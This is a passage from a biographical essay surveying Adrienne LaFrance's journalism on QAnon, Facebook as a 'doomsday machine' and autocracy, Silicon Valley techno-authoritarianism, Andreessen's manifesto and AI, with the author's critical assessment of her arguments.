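Thompson also makes a podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, outside the newsroom. In *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, published by Semafor on October 4, Tani (2026) reported that the podcast had become a source of friction at the magazine. Thompson had interviewed prominent guests, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff complained that his bookings, intentionally or not, undercut the newsroom's own attempts to get such people. Four people familiar with the situation told Semafor that the podcast had caused particular friction between Thompson and Goldberg, who reports to the board rather than to Thompson and has a close relationship with Powell Jobs.

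Owens (2026), in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, found the podcast "pretty harmless". Thompson tells listeners at the start of each episode that it is separate from the newsroom, and the sponsors' money goes back into the company. Owens also thought Thompson deserved some leeway as a chief executive who had helped increase subscriptions.

The disclaimer addresses the worry that Thompson might interfere with coverage, but not the staff's complaint about competition. A technology executive who has given an hour to the head of The Atlantic's business side may see little reason to talk to one of its reporters, who would probably ask harder questions. Altman's appearance is a further problem because his company has a contract with the one Thompson runs.

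LaFrance has some professional interest in the outcome, because the newsroom's podcasts have been part of her job since 2019. But the passages Owens quotes from Semafor's report describe a disagreement between Thompson and Goldberg, as well as complaints from unnamed staff. They do not mention LaFrance, and her job alone is no reason to assume that she complained.

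## How technology and power became LaFrance's subject

LaFrance kept publishing essays while she ran the website and then the newsroom. In 2017 she was still writing about the news business. That April, in "The Problem With WikiTribune", she was sceptical of a plan by Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, for a news site where volunteers would work alongside paid journalists. By 2020 she was writing about what the internet does to the people who use it, and about the companies that profit.

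### QAnon and shared reality

The Atlantic published LaFrance's "The Prophecies of Q" in May 2020, as part of a series on conspiracy thinking in America. QAnon's followers believe that Donald Trump is secretly fighting a Satanic cabal of paedophiles who rule the world, and look for clues in anonymous online posts signed "Q". LaFrance thought the movement was turning into a religion. In a passage that Boing Boing (2020) quoted, she wrote that people had recognised the internet's power early but had missed its "ability to shatter any semblance of shared reality", which undermined democratic government.

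QAnon had some political weight by that summer. When LaFrance discussed her article on the radio programme Fresh Air in August, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a QAnon believer, had just won a Republican primary for Congress in Georgia. Reporters asked Trump about QAnon soon after the interview was recorded. He said he didn't know much about it except that its followers liked him, and they took this as an endorsement, according to KLCC (2020), a public radio station in Oregon.

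LaFrance called QAnon "a mass rejection of reason", a phrase that RNZ's *Should we be worried about the rise of QAnon?* (2020) put to its listeners in New Zealand. Columbia Journalism Review named her in an objection to this view. It argued that many conspiracy theories only teach people to doubt mainstream sources, but QAnon's followers had worked hard to build an institution for producing their own knowledge. LaFrance had partly allowed for this, since she wrote that the movement began from a search for truth, but she argued that followers had to give up empiricism to stay in it. The two accounts can both be right, because people can research a question for months and still refuse to let any fact change their answer. The objection still matters for how to respond to QAnon, because if followers already spend their evenings checking sources, more fact-checking is unlikely to bring them back.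 LaFrance does not appear to have replied.

### Facebook as a machine

LaFrance's essay "Facebook Is a Doomsday Machine" came out on December 15, 2020. The doomsday machine was a Cold War thought experiment about a device that would destroy all human life automatically, so that everyone would be too frightened to start a nuclear war. LaFrance compared Facebook to it because of Facebook's size. She called the danger "megascale", meaning a network so large that nobody can manage what happens on it.

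The essay explains the harm as a cycle, in an extract reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Facebook's Doom Machine* (2020). Advertisers pay for a large and active audience, so Facebook designs features, such as reaction buttons, that make it easy to respond often. Users learn that provocative posts get the most response, so they post more of them. Moderators and fact-checkers therefore can't do much, because they are working against the design. In a passage quoted by the technology blogger John Gruber (2020), LaFrance wrote that the harm was in the "very architecture" of social networks.

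She admitted that the comparison had limits. Facebook cannot flatten a city, and it began because a slightly drunk student was bored one night, according to an extract in *Negation Aspiration vol. 253* (2020). But she then said that both machines were built to control the fate of the world's population, which is hard to reconcile with that origin. The account of the advertising cycle is the better argument, and it doesn't require any such intention.

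Her best evidence of Facebook's power was a change the company made to its algorithm after the 2020 election, which Longreads (2021) highlighted when recommending the essay. For a time, Facebook gave reliable news sources more prominence and partisan pages less. LaFrance took this as proof that one company could alter what billions of people read whenever it liked. The change is good evidence for that, but it also suggests that Facebook could reduce the harm without rebuilding the network, which weakens her claim that the harm is built in.

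The essay ended with a call for a new philosophical and moral framework for living with the social web (Hot Air, *Facebook is a doomsday machine*, 2020). This was very different from proposing a bill in Congress, and LaFrance later made much the same appeal about AI.

### Facebook as a hostile power

Nine months later, LaFrance compared Facebook to a state instead of a machine. In *The Largest Autocracy on Earth* (2021), she called it "a hostile foreign power" and measured it against her list of what a nation needs: land, a currency, a philosophy of governance, and people. Facebook had 2.9 billion monthly users, more than the populations of China and India combined, and was developing a digital currency, Diem. Mark Zuckerberg talked about users as if they were citizens and had once called the terms of service a "governing document". As for land, she noted that Zuckerberg owned 1,300 acres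 on Kauai, in Hawaii.

The part about governance is the most convincing. Zuckerberg controlled about 58 per cent of the voting shares. Facebook had set up an Oversight Board to rule on hard questions about what users could post, and it hired and paid the board's members. LaFrance saw the board as an imitation of a court in a country with an absolute ruler. She also returned to Free Basics, which India had blocked in 2016, and now described it as a kind of annexation.

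Other parts of LaFrance's comparison between Facebook and a state are weaker. She compared Facebook's advertising revenue of $54 billion in half a year with the gross domestic product of whole countries, but GDP measures the value an economy adds, and a company's sales do not. Facebook's planned currency never launched. Regulators resisted it and the project ended in early 2022, which is not how a government's dispute with a rival power usually ends. LaFrance also described Facebook's population as people who "choose to live under Zuckerberg's rule", but the subjects of an autocracy don't have that choice.

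LaFrance answered two defences of Facebook. The first was that social networks are here to stay and people should get used to them. She agreed that nobody should want to go back to the media of the 1980s, and she still thought the internet, smartphones and social media were together a net good, but only if the public insisted on platforms that served its interests. The second came from Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, who wrote in a 2019 memo that Facebook was probably like sugar and that people were entitled to eat too much of it. LaFrance replied that eating too much sugar harms only the person who eats it, while a network of 2.9 billion people can damage a democracy that other people also live in. This is a good reply if Facebook does the damage she described, but the essay mostly asserts that it does.

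In October 2021, LaFrance and journalists at many other outlets were reporting on thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had taken from the company. LaFrance's article on the documents, "History Will Not Judge Us Kindly", opens with the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and a reaction to it in Menlo Park, where Facebook has its headquarters. Hendrix (2021), in *The Facebook Papers*, singled out the article from what he called an avalanche of coverage. The documents let LaFrance report what people inside the company knew, whereas the two earlier essays had argued from its public conduct.

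### The 2023 essay on AI

LaFrance turned to AI in June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Her essay, titled *In Defense of Humanity* in print (LaFrance, 2023), begins in Paris in 1833, where Ralph Waldo Emerson stood before cases of butterflies and shells and felt how closely nature and humankind were connected. The United States was then filling with factories, steamships and telegraph lines. Emerson and the other transcendentalists, a circle of New England writers, responded with a philosophy centred on observing nature. LaFrance wanted a comparable movement for the age of AI, which WNYC's *A Call for a Humanist Movement to Balance AI* (2023) described as a wish for an Emerson of today.

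Some of her proposals were practical. In a much-quoted passage of the essay, published online as *The Coming Humanist Renaissance* (2023), she proposed that people disclose whenever they use AI to communicate with someone. She hoped this rule would encourage spaces for humans only. She also urged people to meet face to face, and called a conversation with an AI "an illusion of connection".

Disclosure would stop some deception, but it might not do much to weaken people's attachment to robots. The volunteers in her 2016 article who hesitated to smash a robot called Frank all knew it was a machine.

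She spoke more freely that summer on *Technically Optimistic*, a podcast made by Emerson Collective, The Atlantic's majority owner. She said that she loved technology, that AI would save lives, and that it was possibly the most consequential technology humans had ever made. She thought people differed from machines because they die and know it, which gives urgency to what they do. She did not think art set people apart, since machines could already make provocative art. She worried that big companies would probably build the machines that people grew attached to, and would want to profit from those people's attention and collect their data. She thought that enough people, by deciding how they wanted to use AI, could change the culture, and that regulation might follow.

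### Techno-authoritarianism

Early in 2024 LaFrance extended her case from Facebook to the whole technology industry in an essay published online as "The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism" and in the March print issue as *The Despots of Silicon Valley* (LaFrance, 2024). The Atlantic reused the online title for an episode of its podcast, Radio Atlantic. The printed text uses the term "authoritarian technocracy". A technocracy is rule by technical experts, and LaFrance called this one authoritarian because its leaders make decisions for a public that never elected them and seldom knows what they decide.

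Her central claim is that greed and hypocrisy do not fully explain how these companies behave. Underneath, she argued, is a coherent ideology, and she listed its beliefs:

- Technological progress is always good, and people should build whatever they can.
- Information should flow without friction, whatever its quality.
- Privacy is out of date.
- People should welcome the day when machines become more intelligent than they are.
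- Nothing should constrain the power of those who build the technology.

The last belief matters most to the argument because someone could hold all the others and still accept being outvoted. LaFrance wrote that Silicon Valley's leaders talk about reason, progress and freedom while leading "an antidemocratic, illiberal movement", as their systems impose these beliefs on everyone else.

LaFrance opened the essay with a private chat from Zuckerberg's time as a student at Harvard, some twenty years earlier. He told a friend that he had more than 4,000 emails, pictures and addresses belonging to other students, who had simply submitted them. He called them "dumb fucks" for trusting him. LaFrance thought the exchange captured the industry's ideology. It is thin evidence for that, because a student's joke does not show what he believed at forty, let alone what his competitors believe. But it accurately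 describes the bargain, in which people hand over personal information for reasons they can't quite give and one person decides what to do with it. She then described what the company did later, including a 2012 experiment in which Facebook secretly altered what users saw to measure the effect on their emotions. This is stronger evidence, because Facebook was by then a large company and the experiment was deliberate.

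After the First World War, a small group of scientists and engineers in New York wanted to replace representative democracy with rule by a technical elite. They failed, LaFrance wrote, because people preferred Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In Italy, the futurists, led by the poet F. T. Marinetti, glorified speed, machines and action for its own sake. Marinetti published the *Manifesto of Futurism* in 1909 and a fascist manifesto ten years later. LaFrance wrote that futurism did not have to lead to fascism. She used this history to show only that a cultural movement that rejects tradition and nurses a grievance can become a political one.

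### Andreessen's case, and LaFrance's answer

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose tweet about India had been reported by LaFrance in 2016, connected the futurists to the present himself. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", about 5,000 words long, on his firm's website. It names Marinetti among the movement's "patron saints" and adapts a passage from his *Manifesto of Futurism*, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

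Andreessen argues that technology can solve any material problem, including the problems it causes, and that people who slow it down therefore do harm, even if nobody sees the victims. He applies this to AI, saying that delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. LaFrance's 2015 article on driverless cars used similar reasoning. Andreessen also rejects the charge of authoritarianism. He lists authoritarianism, monopolies and central planning as enemies in his manifesto, and he thinks the unaccountable people are the credentialed experts who want to control technology from above.

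LaFrance accepted that technology has, on the whole, greatly improved human life. But she rejected the conclusion that any restraint is therefore despicable, which she said made sense only as a religious conviction. She thought Andreessen's description of unelected experts "playing God" with other people's lives fitted Silicon Valley very closely. She called the manifesto extremist but said explicitly that it was not fascist.

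Her answer is effective against the manifesto's most sweeping claims, but less so against its point about invisible victims, which she did not address. Some restraints on technology cause deaths and others prevent them. The only way to tell which is to examine particular technologies and rules, and neither the manifesto nor the essay does much of that.

### Whether rival companies share one ideology

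LaFrance's other large example was OpenAI. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought the technology was too powerful to develop for commercial reasons alone. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and later many billions more. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some members thought he put speed ahead of safety. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow, but he returned to OpenAI within days. LaFrance acknowledged that Altman might well be the right person for the job, but she concluded that scale and profit had taken priority over safety and public accountability.

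The episode also raises a difficulty for LaFrance's view that Silicon Valley shares a creed, because its leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is. By her account, the people running one of its leading companies fired Altman because they disagreed with him about safety. Altman had signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while Andreessen's manifesto denounces talk of "existential risk".

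They may share a way of excusing themselves. Altman told The Atlantic that in a properly functioning world governments would be building artificial general intelligence, and he went on building it. Zuckerberg once told The New Yorker that if Facebook had not created a huge social network, someone else would have. LaFrance cited both remarks as examples of a philosophy of inevitability. They support a narrower claim than hers, that competition pushes people with different beliefs to act the same way. That would be just as worrying for the public, but it would call for different remedies, since changing a competitor's mind does not help if the competition stays the same.

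LaFrance's evidence of a political turn was slight. Trump's share of the vote in Silicon Valley rose from 20 per cent in 2016 to 23 per cent in 2020, an increase she admitted was small, and most of those voters did not run technology companies. She wrote that the main dangers were not yet political in the traditional sense, but a year later they plainly were, with Elon Musk leading the dismantling of federal agencies. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, then asked the historian Margaret O'Mara to choose the best name for what was going on from a list that included "authoritarian technocracy", techno-fascism, techno-feudalism, tech oligarchy and cyber-populism.

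The number of competing names gives some support to the complaint that LaFrance's is vague. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr also uses "techno-authoritarianism", but to mean the fusion of Trump's political project with Silicon Valley's power, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How to Survive the "Broligarchy"*. LaFrance had treated the two as separate dangers and warned that people who worried about the first were overlooking the second. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) goes further than either of them in *Technofascism*, finding striking resemblances between historical fascism and the forms of control that digital technologies have introduced. LaFrance's term is more cautious than his, but she never said what a large technology company would have to do to fall outside it. She does not appear to have published a reply to these doubts.

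### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

Two fears about AI recur in these essays. One is that a few companies will control it and use it for their own benefit. The other is that AI systems will become so capable that nobody controls them, including the companies.

LaFrance has written mainly about technology. In 2024 she said that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were racing to build faster and maximise profit, repeating what had happened with social media. Her claim that they showed no transparency or caution at all was too sweeping, because OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, though it kept the model's size and training data secret.

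The second fear appears only in the background. The subtitle of the 2023 essay refers to "the rise of artificial superintelligence", and LaFrance predicts machines that will soon be "cognitively superior to us all", yet the essay's advice is about honesty and friendship. Her proposals in the two essays don't include a way to test whether a system will obey its makers, or to stop one that doesn't. When she discussed Altman's firing, a dispute about safety, she drew a lesson about money and accountability. On the Emerson Collective podcast, she asked whether people should build something just because they can, and said nobody had seriously dealt with that question yet. It applies to both fears.

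### What LaFrance wants done

LaFrance wrote in 2024 that she had long been closer to Andreessen's view of regulation and had expected the values that best served the public to win in time. She had since decided that regulation was necessary because the industry's leaders would not act in the public interest. She wanted children protected and monopolies broken up, but she still doubted that governments could regulate the social web without doing harm. She cited Europe's right to be forgotten, which lets people have some links about themselves removed from search results, as a danger to the public's right to know.

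She also wanted universities to lead again in developing technology, and suggested that Harvard, Stanford and MIT form a consortium, given that their endowments totalled roughly $110 billion. Less of that money is available than the total suggests, because universities spend only a few per cent of an endowment each year and donors have restricted much of the rest. The second fear would also apply to a university that built a very capable AI.

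In the rest of her programme, she asked readers to agree on norms about phones for teenagers, YouTube in classrooms and privacy, and to treat their attention as a vote. In 2021 she had been less hopeful about such efforts. She thought users had more power over Facebook than anyone else but would probably not bring it down, because it could lose a billion of them and still have two billion left. Norms can work without a mass boycott, though, since a school can ban phones on its own.

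In the 2024 essay, LaFrance wrote that "our intellectual output is not a mere training manual" for AI that would mimic and plagiarise people. The line became awkward later that year, when The Atlantic's business side licensed the magazine's archive to OpenAI.

### Hawaii again

LaFrance wrote about an older kind of power in "The Hawaiians Who Want Their Nation Back," an article in the January 2025 issue on the movement to restore Hawaiian sovereignty. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European businessmen and residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while American troops stood by in Honolulu. The United States annexed the islands five years later, and in 1993 Congress apologised for the American role in the overthrow. Restoring the nation would go much further than federal recognition, which would give Native Hawaiians a government within the United States. The members of Congress LaFrance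 covered for Civil Beat had supported recognition.

LaFrance accused Facebook of colonialism in 2016 and again in 2021, and the overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom is also a useful check on that language. India was able to turn Facebook away, but Hawaii's queen never got her throne back, even though the kingdom protested to Washington and President Grover Cleveland agreed that the overthrow was wrong.
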